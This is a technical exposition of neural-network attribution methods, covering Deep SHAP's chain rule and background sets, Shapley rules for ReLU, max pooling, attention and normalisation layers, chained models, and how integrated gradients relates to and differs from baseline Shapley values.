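In *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), Lundberg and Lee suggested that Shapley values could justify linearisation choices that DeepLIFT's designers had made by intuition. They later turned this suggestion into an algorithm, Deep SHAP, in the paper that introduced SHAP. Computing Shapley values for a whole network is impractical, but a network is a composition of simple functions whose individual Shapley values are often easy to compute. Deep SHAP computes these values exactly and combines them using DeepLIFT's chain rule.

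Suppose the features $x_i$ feed hidden units $h_j$, which feed the output $f$. Let $\phi_j(f)$ be the Shapley value of $h_j$ in a game played with $f$ alone, and $\phi_i(h_j)$ the Shapley value of $x_i$ in a game played with $h_j$ alone. Dividing each by the change in its own input gives two sets of multipliers:

$$m_{h_jf}=\frac{\phi_j(f)}{h_j-\mathbb{E}[h_j]},\qquad m_{x_ih_j}=\frac{\phi_i(h_j)}{x_i-\mathbb{E}[x_i]}.$$

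The chain rule combines them into an estimate for the whole network:

$$\phi_i\approx\bigl(x_i-\mathbb{E}[x_i]\bigr)\sum_j m_{x_ih_j}\,m_{h_jf}.$$

Lundberg and Lee use the mean input as the baseline because they replace the average output over many values of the absent features with the output at those features' average values. This replacement assumes the model is linear.

The formula doesn't make clear whether a hidden unit's reference value is its average activation over the data or its activation on the average input. These generally differ, and the contributions only add up if every layer uses the second, as DeepLIFT does by running the network on the baseline. In *Explaining a series of models by propagating Shapley values*, Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2022) wrote that the original description was so brief and informal that it was hard to know exactly what the method entailed. They read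 it as DeepLIFT's Rescale rule with an average baseline.

The experiments in the 2017 paper provide little evidence for Deep SHAP's backward pass. In a test on handwritten digits, the attributions labelled SHAP came from Kernel SHAP, which fits a regression to the network's outputs on sampled coalitions. The test showed that pixels chosen using better Shapley estimates were more influential than those chosen using the original DeepLIFT, but it did not measure how close Deep SHAP comes to those estimates.

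### From the mean input to a background set

The problem with the mean baseline appears even in a network with one ReLU. Let $f(x_1,x_2)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$, and suppose we explain the input $(2,1)$ using a background set of two rows, $(0,2)$ and $(4,0)$. The network outputs 1 for the explained input and 0 and 4 for the two rows. The average background prediction is 2, so the attributions should sum to $1-2=-1$.

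The mean of the two rows is $(2,1)$, which is the explained input itself. Nothing differs from the baseline, so both features get zero.

Against the row $(0,2)$, the ReLU's input rises from −2 to 1 and its output from 0 to 1, so the Rescale multiplier is $\tfrac13$. Feature $x_1$ rises by 2 with weight 1, and $x_2$ falls by 1 with weight −1, which gives contributions of $\tfrac23$ and $\tfrac13$. The exact Shapley values are ½ each, because changing either feature alone leaves the output at 0. Against $(4,0)$, the ReLU's input stays positive whichever features change, so the network acts as a linear function there and Rescale is exact.

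| Baseline | Output change | Rescale | Exact Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(0,2)$ | 0 to 1 | $(\tfrac23,\tfrac13)$ | $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ |
| $(4,0)$ | 4 to 1 | $(-2,-1)$ | $(-2,-1)$ |
| **Average of the two rows** | **2 to 1** | $(-\tfrac23,-\tfrac13)$ | $(-\tfrac34,-\tfrac14)$ |
| Mean input, $(2,1)$ | 1 to 1 | $(0,0)$ | $(0,0)$ |

The last row is zero in both columns, so DeepLIFT's rules don't cause this useless result. An exact calculation with the mean baseline would also give zero. Averaged Rescale gives the correct total but divides it slightly incorrectly among the inputs.

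Chen and colleagues made this correction in 2019. They run the propagation once for each background example and average the attributions, because the marginal Shapley value is the average of the baseline Shapley values.

The name "DeepSHAP" has since been used for two methods. The preprint of *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2021) used it for the averaged method. The journal version a year later calls the extended method G-DeepSHAP and reserves "DeepSHAP" for the 2017 mean-baseline version, although most people now use the name for the averaged method. Some newer papers also use the old definition. *DeepCSHAP* (Eilers and Jiang, 2024), which adapts the method to networks that compute with complex numbers, uses the expected input in the multiplier, and *On the interpretability of neural network decoders* (2025) uses the mean of the training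 data as its reference.

### The algorithm and its cost

For an explained input $x$ and a background set of $K$ examples, the averaged method works as follows.

1. Run the network on $x$ and store the activation of every unit.
2. Run the network on each background example $b$ and store those activations too.
3. For each $b$, start at the chosen output with a multiplier of 1 and work backwards. At each operation, use the two stored sets of values to calculate the local multipliers, then combine them with the chain rule.
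4. At the input, multiply each feature's multiplier by its change, $x_i-b_i$.
5. Average the $K$ resulting attributions for each feature.

This takes $K+1$ forward passes and $K$ backward passes, regardless of the number of features. The analyst can reuse the background activations to explain another input, but must repeat the backward passes because the multipliers depend on both runs. The background examples don't affect each other, so a graphics processor can handle many at once.

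A 32 by 32 colour image has 3,072 input values, so a sampling method that treats each value as a feature needs about 3,072 network evaluations for each random ordering of the features. DeepSHAP with 1,000 background images takes roughly as much computation as one or two of these orderings, and a sampling method needs many orderings before its estimates stabilise.

Step 5 adds sampling noise if the background set is a random draw from a larger dataset. Chen and colleagues recommend repeating the explanation with fresh draws to see whether it changes. They found that 1,000 baselines gave consistent attributions. Adding baselines does not correct the bias from the local rules. In the example above, a million copies of the same two rows would still give $(-\tfrac23,-\tfrac13)$.

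Summing the attributions is an easy way to catch mistakes in an implementation. Eilers and Jiang ran this check on a digit classifier and found an average discrepancy of about 0.00001 on outputs that averaged 39. Passing the check does not show that the split between features is right, since the averaged Rescale result in the example also passes.

### Activation functions

The Rescale rule is the exact local solution for a nonlinearity with one input. The error in the row $(0,2)$ comes from solving the nonlinearity separately from the weighted sum before it.

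Chen and colleagues describe the alternatives as points on a scale. Each treats the weighted sum and its nonlinearity together as one function, divides the function's inputs into $k$ groups, calculates exact Shapley values for the groups, and shares each group's credit linearly among its members. Rescale uses one group and RevealCancel uses two. Using as many groups as inputs gives an exact solution for the unit, but the computation grows exponentially with $k$.

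RevealCancel's accuracy also depends on how it groups the inputs. With the baseline $(0,2)$, both contributions to the ReLU's input are positive (2 and 1), so RevealCancel puts them in the same group and does no better than Rescale. Splitting them at their mean of 1.5 instead puts each feature in its own group and recovers the exact values $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$. Chen and colleagues tested this variant in 2019 on $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2+x_3+x_4+100)$, with a zero baseline and 100 random inputs between −1,000 and 1,000. It came much closer to the exact values than Rescale and modestly closer than the original RevealCancel. The result is encouraging, but a test on a single unit with four inputs is weak evidence about how the variant would perform in a deep network.

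### Max pooling

A max-pooling layer passes on the largest activation in each small patch of an image. Its Shapley values are easy to compute if all the inputs have the same baseline value. Lundberg and Lee illustrated this with a story about three men who answer 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly. They share a prize of one dollar for each correct answer by the best scorer. Either of the top two could have earned the first four dollars alone, so they split those equally, and the best scorer gets the fifth. The Shapley values are therefore 3, 2 and 0 dollars. When Lundberg and Lee asked 52 people to divide the money, the most common answer was much closer to the Shapley values than to the original DeepLIFT's allocation.

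Inside a network, though, the pooled units usually have different baseline activations. A NIPS 2017 reviewer found that the submitted algorithm did not handle this case correctly. With inputs of 10 and 6 and baselines of 9 and 0, the second input can never affect the maximum, so the correct Shapley values are 1 and 0, but the algorithm gave the second input a value of 3. Lundberg and Lee fixed the problem before publication.

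One way to solve the general case is to cut the output into horizontal slices. Consider a level $t$ and suppose that $p$ of the inputs exceed it only when present, while $q$ exceed it only when absent, that is, at their baseline values. If any other input exceeds $t$ in both states, the maximum is always above $t$ and nobody earns credit at that level. Otherwise the maximum is at or below $t$ only when all $q$ inputs are present and all $p$ are absent. Counting the orders in which one arrival changes this gives the credit per unit of height:

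$$+\frac{q!\,(p-1)!}{(p+q)!}\ \text{ to each of the } p \text{ inputs},\qquad -\frac{p!\,(q-1)!}{(p+q)!}\ \text{ to each of the } q \text{ inputs}.$$

For example, let the inputs be $(2,1)$ and their baselines $(0,3)$, so the maximum falls from 3 to 2.

| Level | Input 1 exceeds it | Input 2 exceeds it | Credit to input 1 | Credit to input 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | only when present | always | 0 | 0 |
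| 1 to 2 | only when present | only when absent | ½ | −½ |
| 2 to 3 | never | only when absent | 0 | −1 |
| **Total** | | | **½** | **−1½** |

An ordinary gradient would follow the winning input and give it a contribution of 2, although the output went down.

With $n$ inputs there are fewer than $2n$ slices between the sorted values, and each slice updates at most $n$ inputs. The computation therefore takes quadratic time in $n$, matching the time Lundberg and Lee state for their algorithm, while enumeration takes about $n2^n$ operations. Eilers and Jiang also achieve quadratic time for complex-valued pooling, with a separate baseline for each input. The NIPS reviewer worried that even a quadratic algorithm would be awkward to run on a GPU without slowing the backward pass.

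### Products, attention and normalisation

For a product $ab$ that starts from $a_0b_0$, the exact local solution is the rule from the 2016 DeepLIFT preprint. Written as contributions instead of multipliers, it is

$$\phi_a=\frac{(a-a_0)(b+b_0)}{2},\qquad \phi_b=\frac{(b-b_0)(a+a_0)}{2}.$$

An attention layer's output is a sum of such products, each an attention weight times a component of a value vector. The Shapley values for a sum are the sums of the Shapley values for its terms, so applying the rule to every product gives exact Shapley values for this step. The same is true of the dot products of queries and keys.

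DeepSHAP can't use the LRP shortcut of holding attention weights constant, because completeness would fail. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) shows how to implement this shortcut with gradient times input. With the attention weight $a$ held constant, the value $b$ receives $a(b-b_0)$, which leaves $(a-a_0)b_0$ unassigned unless the baseline value $b_0$ is zero or the attention weight is the same in both runs ($a=a_0$).

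A product of three factors is harder to attribute because applying the two-factor rule twice gives results that depend on how the factors are grouped. This is pointed out in *MambaLIFT* (2026), which presents an attribution method for an image model that multiplies three signals together. With zero baselines, the exact Shapley values of $abc$ give each factor a third of the product, whereas treating it as $(ab)c$ gives $c$ half and $a$ and $b$ a quarter each.

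Softmax, which turns attention scores into weights, doesn't fit any of these rules directly. Each of its outputs depends on every score, so a propagation method can't pass credit straight through it, as *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) notes. One option is to break softmax into exponentials, a sum, a reciprocal and a product, all of which have exact local solutions.

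Combining those solutions still doesn't give exact Shapley values for softmax. Suppose there are two scores, and both exponentials rise from 1 to 3. The first softmax weight starts and ends at ½. If only the first score changed, this weight would be ¾, and if only the second changed, it would be ¼, so the exact Shapley values are $(\tfrac14,-\tfrac14)$. In the decomposed version, the numerator rises from 1 to 3 and the reciprocal of the sum falls from ½ to $\tfrac16$. The product rule assigns $\tfrac23$ to the numerator and $-\tfrac23$ to the reciprocal. The first score gets all of the numerator's attribution, and each score gets half of the reciprocal's, so the final attributions are $(\tfrac13,-\tfrac13)$. Their total is correct, but each is a third too large in magnitude.

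Eilers and Jiang list normalisation layers with the linear layers, which is correct for batch normalisation after training because it then uses stored means and variances. LayerNorm, however, calculates its standard deviation from the activations it is normalising, so the standard deviation usually differs between the explained input and the baseline. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations* passes relevance through normalisation unchanged. DeepSHAP can't do that and keep completeness, because the layer changes the difference between the input's activations and the baseline's. It can instead treat the layer as a product of the centred activation and the reciprocal of the standard deviation, with the same kind of approximation as for softmax.

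### What a different background changes

Chen and colleagues used the image dataset CIFAR-10 to show how a background set changes an explanation. They trained a convolutional network that classified 75.56 percent of test images correctly, then explained its predictions for a plane, a horse and an ostrich, all of them dark. The dark pixels got very little credit with an all-black baseline, but a large share with 1,000 random training images as baselines.

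Chen and colleagues saw the same pattern with integrated gradients and with a sampling method, which confirms that the baseline is responsible. Zero is the correct baseline Shapley value for a black pixel when the baseline is black, although they call the effect bias. The experiment is a good argument for using a different baseline for these images, but it doesn't measure DeepSHAP's error or compare the background set with the mean baseline of 2017.

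The 2022 version illustrates the same point by repeating the earlier mortality comparison for a 74-year-old man. His age and sex again stand out when he is compared with the general population. When he is compared with other older men, sex has no effect, age matters less, and physical activity matters much more.

To avoid choosing the comparison group by hand, Chen and colleagues divided the training data into eight clusters by age and sex. For each person whose prediction they explained, they used that person's cluster as the background set. They tested this on 1,137 older men by replacing each man's highest-ranked features with the cluster's average values. Attributions from the matching background predicted the effect on the model's output much better than attributions from the general population. The test partly favors the matching background, since the replacement values came from the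 same cluster. The result does confirm that the two sets of attributions are suited to different questions, and that the analyst should pick the background that fits the question.

### Chains of different models

The chain rule can also apply to pieces other than network layers. For example, a bank might feed a credit score from a neural network into a final model made of decision trees. Trees have no useful gradient, but a fast algorithm called TreeSHAP calculates their baseline Shapley values exactly. Chen and colleagues combine the attributions from the two models using what they call the generalised rescale rule.

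Suppose a first model turns the features into outputs $h_j$, and a second model turns those into a prediction. TreeSHAP gives each $h_j$ an attribution $\psi_j$, and DeepLIFT gives feature $i$ a contribution $\phi_i(h_j)$ to the change in $h_j$. The feature's total is

$$\phi_i=\sum_j \phi_i(h_j)\,\frac{\psi_j}{\Delta h_j}.$$

The input attributions still satisfy completeness, because the contributions $\phi_i(h_j)$ sum over $i$ to $\Delta h_j$, which cancels the denominator, and the $\psi_j$ sum to the change in the prediction. As before, the method repeats this calculation for each baseline and averages the results.

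When $\Delta h_j$ is zero, the rule sets the fraction to zero, whereas DeepLIFT substitutes a derivative. This creates an exception to the proof by Chen and colleagues that the rule is exact for chains of linear models. For example, suppose the first model computes $h=x_1-x_2$ and the second returns $h$. At $(1,1)$ with baseline $(0,0)$, the exact Shapley values are $(1,-1)$, but the rule gives $(0,0)$ because $h$ is zero at both points.

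The 2019 paper tested such a chain on a simulated dataset, Corgroups60. It has 1,000 rows and 60 features in groups of three, with correlations of 0.99 within each group. Only one feature in each group affects the outcome. An LSTM network extracted features from the data and passed them to a boosted-tree model. Chen and colleagues set all the inputs to their means, restored them one at a time in order of absolute attribution, and recorded how quickly the model's accuracy recovered. DeepSHAP with the Rescale rule did slightly better than two sampling methods, Kernel SHAP with 2,000 samples and IME with 4,000. All three used the same 20 background examples.

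Kernel SHAP and IME approach the true Shapley values as their samples increase, but DeepSHAP doesn't, so its small lead can't be evidence that it targets more accurate values than they do. Chen and colleagues suggest that noise made the sampling methods perform worse, which is plausible at those sample sizes. The test also depends only on the ranking of the features, so doubling every attribution would not change the result.

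Later experiments on real data gave similar results. The 2022 paper reports that the chain method was about ten times faster than the sampling methods at explaining a convolutional network that fed a boosted-tree classifier of handwritten zeros. Replacing the tenth of pixels that the chain method ranked highest changed the prediction about as much as replacing IME's top tenth, and more than replacing Kernel SHAP's.

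The same paper simulates a lender that combines its own data with a fraud score and a credit score from other companies. Explaining only the lender's model shows that the two scores matter, which is little help to an applicant. A sampling method could explain the whole chain, but it would need access to all three models. With the generalised rule, the lender calculates attributions for the scores and sends them to the companies that produced them, and each company distributes its score's attribution among its own inputs. The companies must agree on a set of baselines but can keep their models private. In the simulation, the method attributed the fraud score's influence mostly to the age of the applicant's oldest account, and the credit score's to how recently the applicant had missed payments.

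Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates are biased and can differ between two models that compute the same function in different ways. They recommend the method for debugging and for finding hypotheses to investigate. For high-stakes decisions, they suggest running an unbiased method until it converges or using a model simple enough to understand directly, though they concede that neither may be possible when several companies own different parts of the system.

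The chain rule can also help debug a model, because the last function in the chain can be the model's error instead of its prediction. Chen and colleagues trained a mortality model on survey data from 1999 to 2008, then changed some later participants' weights from kilograms to pounds. Attributions of the prediction looked much the same. Attributions of the error revealed the wrong units among people who had died, because the model associated higher weight with lower mortality and the inflated weights made its predictions worse. They did not reveal the problem among survivors, since the inflated weights only made the model's correct predictions more confident.

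## How are integrated gradients related to the Shapley value?

DeepSHAP works through a network piece by piece, so its attributions can depend on how the network is built. Integrated gradients treats the network as a single function and averages the gradient over a straight line of inputs from the baseline to the input being explained. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced the method and pointed out that it corresponds to the Aumann–Shapley value, a rule from economics for sharing costs. Integrated gradients therefore gives a kind of Shapley value for a game in which features can be partly present, whereas baseline Shapley values come from a game in which each feature is either fully present or absent.

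### The average gradient along a line

Gradient times input fails on saturated networks because it uses only the slope at the explained input. Integrated gradients uses the average slope on the way there:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i=(x_i-b_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(b+t(x-b)\bigr)\,dt.$$

The line runs from the baseline at $t=0$ to the explained input at $t=1$. For a photograph with a black baseline, the points in between are dimmed copies of the photograph.

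For the saturated network from earlier, $f=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x_1-x_2)$, at $(1,1)$ with baseline $(0,0)$, integrated gradients gives each feature its exact Shapley value, ½. Along the straight line from the baseline to the input, each feature's slope is 1 until both features reach ½ and 0 after that, so it averages ½.

Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. Let $h(t)=f(b+t(x-b))$ be the network's output along the line. By the chain rule, $h'(t)=\sum_i (x_i-b_i)\,\partial f/\partial x_i$, so

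$$f(x)-f(b)=h(1)-h(0)=\int_0^1 h'(t)\,dt=\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i.$$

ReLU networks have kinks, where the gradient doesn't exist. Sundararajan and colleagues assumed only that the function is continuous and has a gradient almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, pointed out that this assumption is too weak. Cantor's staircase function is continuous and has slope zero almost everywhere, yet it climbs from 0 to 1. Lerma and Lucas proved completeness under two stronger conditions. The function must be Lipschitz, meaning its output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in input, and it must have a gradient at almost every point on the straight line from the baseline to the input.

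ReLU networks always meet the first condition and usually meet the second. An exception is $\max(x_1,x_2)$ at $(1,1)$ with a zero baseline. Integrated gradients is undefined here because neither partial derivative exists along the straight line from the baseline to the input, where $x_1=x_2$, as Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2025) note in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*.

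### Cutting features into parts

In a 1974 publication, Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley extended the Shapley value to games with a continuum of players, each too small to matter alone. The extension suits cost sharing, where $f$ gives the cost of a project as a function of each participant's demand, because demand is often divisible and a participant could have asked for half as much. The ordinary Shapley value counts each participant's whole demand at once, while the Aumann–Shapley value charges for it in small increments.

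Sundararajan and Najmi connect Shapley values to integrated gradients by splitting each feature's change from baseline into $m$ equal parts, treating every part as a separate player, calculating ordinary Shapley values, and summing the values of each feature's parts. For a smooth function, these sums approach integrated gradients as $m$ grows.

The function $x_1x_2^2$ shows this happening. Let the explained input be $(1,1)$ and the baseline $(0,0)$. Give every part an independent random arrival time between 0 and 1, which puts the parts in a random order. A part of $x_1$ that arrives at time $t$ adds $1/m$ times the square of the fraction of $x_2$ already present. That fraction has mean $t$ and variance $t(1-t)/m$, so its square averages $t^2+t(1-t)/m$. Together, the $m$ parts of $x_1$ receive

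$$\int_0^1\Bigl(t^2+\frac{t(1-t)}{m}\Bigr)dt=\frac13+\frac1{6m}.$$

| Parts per feature | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (baseline Shapley value) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 5/12 | 7/12 |
| 10 | 7/20 | 13/20 |
| Limit (integrated gradients) | 1/3 | 2/3 |

When features are added whole, either all of $x_2$ or none of it is present when $x_1$ is added. When they are added in tiny parts, almost exactly a fraction $t$ of every feature is present at time $t$, so the inputs stay close to the straight line from the baseline to the explained input. On that line, the slope with respect to $x_1$ is $x_2^2=t^2$, and its average is ⅓.

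### Owen's formula

The game theorist Guillermo Owen found in 1972 that the ordinary Shapley value is also an integral along a diagonal. His formula uses the multilinear extension of a game, which is the expected payoff when each player $i$ takes part independently with probability $t_i$:

$$V(t_1,\dots,t_n)=\sum_{S\subseteq N}v(S)\prod_{i\in S}t_i\prod_{j\notin S}(1-t_j).$$

The Shapley value is

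$$\phi_i(v)=\int_0^1\frac{\partial V}{\partial t_i}(t,\dots,t)\,dt.$$

This holds because the slope of $V$ with respect to $t_i$ is the expected amount that $i$ adds to a random coalition of the other players. When all the probabilities equal $t$, a particular coalition $S$ forms with probability $t^{|S|}(1-t)^{n-|S|-1}$. Integrating this over $t$ from 0 to 1 gives $|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!/n!$, which is the weight of $S$ in Shapley's formula.

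Integrated gradients has the same form. Write the model as a function of how far each feature has moved from its baseline:

$$F(t_1,\dots,t_n)=f\bigl(b_1+t_1(x_1-b_1),\dots,b_n+t_n(x_n-b_n)\bigr).$$

Then

$$\mathrm{IG}_i=\int_0^1\frac{\partial F}{\partial t_i}(t,\dots,t)\,dt.$$

For the baseline game, $V$ and $F$ are equal at every corner of the unit cube, where each $t_i$ is 0 or 1, but they can differ everywhere else. In $V$, $t_i$ is the probability that feature $i$ is fully present, while in $F$ it is the fraction of the feature that is present. For $x_1x_2^2$ at $(1,1)$, $V=t_1t_2$ and $F=t_1t_2^2$, so the credit to $x_1$ is the integral of $t$ under $V$ and of $t^2$ under $F$.

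This also explains the difference in computation. $V$ depends on the network's output at all $2^n$ corners, whereas one backward pass gives every slope of $F$ at a point. The survey by Chen and colleagues includes estimators that sample the coalitions in $V$ rather than evaluating all of them.

The choice of paths can equally explain the difference. A baseline Shapley value averages over $n!$ paths that run along the edges of the cube and switch one feature at a time, while integrated gradients follows a single straight line through the cube's interior. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A New Baseline Assumption of Integated Gradients Based on Shaply value*, call the straight line a shortcut and warn that it can misstate the contributions of individual features. Their warning is correct if the target is the ordinary Shapley value.

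### Where the two values agree

The two integrals agree whenever $F=V$. This happens if the model is multilinear, meaning that it is linear in each feature while the others stay fixed, as in $3x_1+x_1x_2-2x_1x_2x_3$. Then $F$ is multilinear too. A multilinear function is determined by its values at the corners, and $F$ and $V$ have the same corner values, so they are the same function.

In *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation*, Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2022) expanded the integral directly to prove that integrated gradients gives the Shapley values for a simple product. It therefore gives the exact Shapley values for the three-factor product that DeepSHAP's two-factor rule splits unevenly.

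The two values also agree for a sum of one-variable functions, $f(x)=\sum_i f_i(x_i)$. Switching feature $i$ from $b_i$ to $x_i$ changes the output by $f_i(x_i)-f_i(b_i)$ no matter which other features are present, so this difference is its Shapley value. The slope for feature $i$ depends only on $x_i$, so integrating it along the line gives the same difference. Both methods are linear in the model, so they agree for any sum of multilinear and one-variable functions.

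Even when integrated gradients and the Shapley value agree for a function, they can differ for a network trained on data from it. Feng and colleagues generated 10,000 noisy samples from a sum of five one-variable functions and fitted ReLU networks to them. The two values differed slightly for these networks because the networks only approximated the sum. A second simulation used a function with interactions such as $x_3x_4^2$ and $\max(x_5,x_6)$, for which the two values already differ. Fitting a network did not make those differences much larger.

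For $x_1x_2^2$ with any baseline $b$, the Shapley value and integrated gradients both credit $x_1$ with $x_1-b_1$ times an average of $x_2^2$. The Shapley value averages $x_2^2$ over the two ends of the straight line from the baseline to the input, while integrated gradients averages it along the whole line. The difference is $(x_1-b_1)(x_2-b_2)^2/6$, so moving the baseline halfway towards the input divides it by eight.

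### Equal shares or shares by exponent

The same pattern holds for any monomial $x_1^{p_1}\cdots x_n^{p_n}$ with a zero baseline. The output stays at zero until every feature with a positive exponent is present, so the Shapley value splits the credit equally among them. For integrated gradients, let $p$ be the sum of the exponents. Multiplying the slope for feature $i$ by $x_i$ gives $p_i f$, and shrinking the whole input by a factor $t$ multiplies $f$ by $t^p$. Therefore

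$$\mathrm{IG}_i=p_i f(x)\int_0^1 t^{p-1}dt=\frac{p_i}{p}f(x).$$

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn use the example function $x_1^{100}x_2$. The Shapley value gives each feature half of the attribution, while integrated gradients gives $x_1$ a hundred times as much as $x_2$. They find the integrated gradients split more equitable.

Many smooth functions are sums of monomials around the baseline, so the two rules also apply to them. The first example in this reference, $(x_1+x_2)^3$ at $(5,1)$, expands into four terms.

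| Term | Value | Shapley credit to $x_1$, $x_2$ | Integrated gradients credit to $x_1$, $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1^3$ | 125 | 125, 0 | 125, 0 |
| $3x_1^2x_2$ | 75 | 37.5, 37.5 | 50, 25 |
| $3x_1x_2^2$ | 15 | 7.5, 7.5 | 5, 10 |
| $x_2^3$ | 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| **Total** | **216** | **170, 46** | **180, 36** |

Sundararajan and Najmi think the integrated gradients totals look slightly more principled, because they are in the same 5 to 1 ratio as the features.

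### The axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because they distrusted experiments. A common test is to alter the top-ranked pixels and see how far the score drops, but the score might drop only because the altered image looks like nothing in the training data. They started from two requirements. *Sensitivity* means that if the input and baseline differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature must get some credit. Gradient times input violates this on saturated networks. *Implementation invariance* means that two networks that compute the same function must get the same attributions, which rules out DeepLIFT and LRP. Their counterexample is the pair

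$$\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)-1-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\bigr)\quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\bigr).$$

These have the same output for every input. At $(3,1)$ with a zero baseline, the Rescale rule gives $(\tfrac32,-\tfrac12)$ for the first network and $(2,-1)$ for the second. Integrated gradients gives $(\tfrac32,-\tfrac12)$ for both, which is also the exact Shapley value. (On a single ReLU unit, Rescale and integrated gradients always agree.)

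Baseline Shapley values meet both requirements too. Both methods also satisfy completeness, linearity, zero credit for unused features (the "dummy" axiom) and equal credit for interchangeable features with equal values. They are also affine scale invariant, so their attributions don't change if a temperature is given in Fahrenheit instead of Celsius. Sundararajan and Najmi therefore needed one further axiom to single out each method.

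| Axiom | Requirement | Baseline Shapley | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand monotonicity | If the output never falls as a feature rises, raising that feature never lowers its credit | Yes | No |
| Proportionality | If the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero, credit is proportional to feature values | No | Yes |

Shapley values violate proportionality for $(x_1+x_2)^3$ at $(5,1)$ with a zero baseline, because they split the credit 170 to 46 instead of 5 to 1. Integrated gradients violate demand monotonicity for $\min(x_1,x_2)$. At $(1,3)$ with a zero baseline, $x_1$ is the smaller feature all along the straight line from the baseline, so it gets the full credit of 1. Raising $x_1$ to 5 increases the output to 3 but makes $x_2$ the smaller feature, so the credit to $x_1$ falls to 0. The Shapley value of $x_1$ rises from ½ to 1½ with the same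 change.

Sundararajan and Najmi's uniqueness statements omit completeness, which they need. Otherwise, a method that gave every feature zero would satisfy all the listed axioms.

### Disputes over uniqueness

"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" (2017) argued that integrated gradients was special based on two claims, both of which turned out to be false as stated. The first was that only path methods, which integrate the gradient along any path from baseline to input, straight or not, satisfy completeness, linearity, dummy and implementation invariance. The second was that integrated gradients is the only path method that treats symmetric features equally.

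The first claim relied on Eric Friedman's 2004 theorem about cost sharing. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, pointed out that the theorem assumes costs never fall when demand rises and that nobody's share is negative. A neural network's output can fall as an input rises, so attributions must be allowed to be negative, which also permits integration paths that double back.

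For example, consider $x_1x_2$ at $(1,1)$ with a zero baseline, and a path that first loops around the square through $(1,0)$, $(1,1)$ and $(0,1)$ back to $(0,0)$, then follows the diagonal to $(1,1)$. The loop gives $x_1$ a credit of −1 and $x_2$ a credit of 1. The diagonal adds ½ to each, for a total of $(-\tfrac12,\tfrac32)$. This path method satisfies all four axioms, but it gives $x_1$ negative credit even though raising $x_1$ never lowers the output anywhere in the square. An average of paths that move each feature in only one direction could not give $x_1$ negative credit here.

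Lundstrom and colleagues repaired the claim by adding another axiom, non-decreasing positivity, which requires that no feature get negative credit if the output never falls as features move from baseline to input. For smooth models, the methods that satisfy completeness, linearity, dummy and this axiom are exactly the weighted averages of one-directional path methods. Baseline Shapley values are such an average, so the repaired result does not favour integrated gradients over them. Sundararajan and colleagues had already acknowledged that the Shapley value qualifies if averaging over several paths is allowed.

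Lerma and Lucas found the problem with the second claim. The symmetry axiom applies only when two interchangeable features have the same baseline and the same input value, so a path can bend in every other case without violating the axiom. They constructed a path that does this, but called it artificial and saw no reason to stop using the straight line.

Other researchers have since proposed curved paths for practical reasons. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) chooses its path adaptively to reduce noise, and the paper proves that the method preserves symmetry. Salek and Enguehard (2025), in *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks*, argue that straight paths can cause misattributions and replace them with shortest paths under a distance measure derived from the model. Because both paths depend on the model, the attributions for a sum of two models may not equal the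 sum of the attributions for each model.

Lundstrom and colleagues also found a gap in Sundararajan and Najmi's 2020 proof. The proof splits the model into a difference of two non-decreasing functions and applies cost-sharing theorems to each, which again assumes the shares are non-negative.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's 2025 paper rigorously establishes the uniqueness of integrated gradients. Integrated gradients is the only one-directional path method that satisfies both symmetry and affine scale invariance. One set of properties that uniquely identifies it among all attribution methods is linearity, completeness, affine scale invariance, non-decreasing positivity and proportionality.

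Another set uses *symmetric monotonicity*, which requires that if one feature's slope never exceeds another's between baseline and input, the first gets no more credit per unit of change. In the cube example, the two slopes are equal everywhere, so both features should get the same credit per unit. Integrated gradients gives each feature 36 per unit, while Shapley gives 34 and 46.

These theorems are correct, but people can still disagree about which axioms to accept. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that proportionality seems more natural for dividing money than for explaining a model, and they think it unlikely that any single attribution method is best.

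### Which value to prefer

The strongest case for integrated gradients is practical. Sundararajan and colleagues note that it usually needs at most a few hundred gradient calculations, while sampling Shapley values for a 100 by 100 image takes 10,000 network evaluations for each random order. They also worry that Shapley sampling, which combines some pixels from the explained image with others from the baseline, may create inputs unlike anything in the training data, whereas integrated gradients only dims the image. This second argument is weaker for tabular data, where integrated gradients can also create unrealistic inputs, such as a value halfway between two categories.

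Intuition about small examples gives little basis for choosing between integrated gradients and the Shapley value. For the minimum of two features, Sundararajan and colleagues call the smaller one critical, which favours integrated gradients, but they admit that the choice is somewhat subjective.

The Shapley value is easier to justify than integrated gradients when the units of measurement are arbitrary. It uses the model's output only at combinations of baseline and input values, so recoding a feature can't change it. Integrated gradients stays the same when a feature's scale or zero point changes, but other recodings can change it. For example, if the model $x_1x_2^2$ received $u=x_2^2$ as its second feature, the function would become $x_1u$ and the integrated gradients at $(1,1)$ would change from $(\tfrac13,\tfrac23)$ to $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$.

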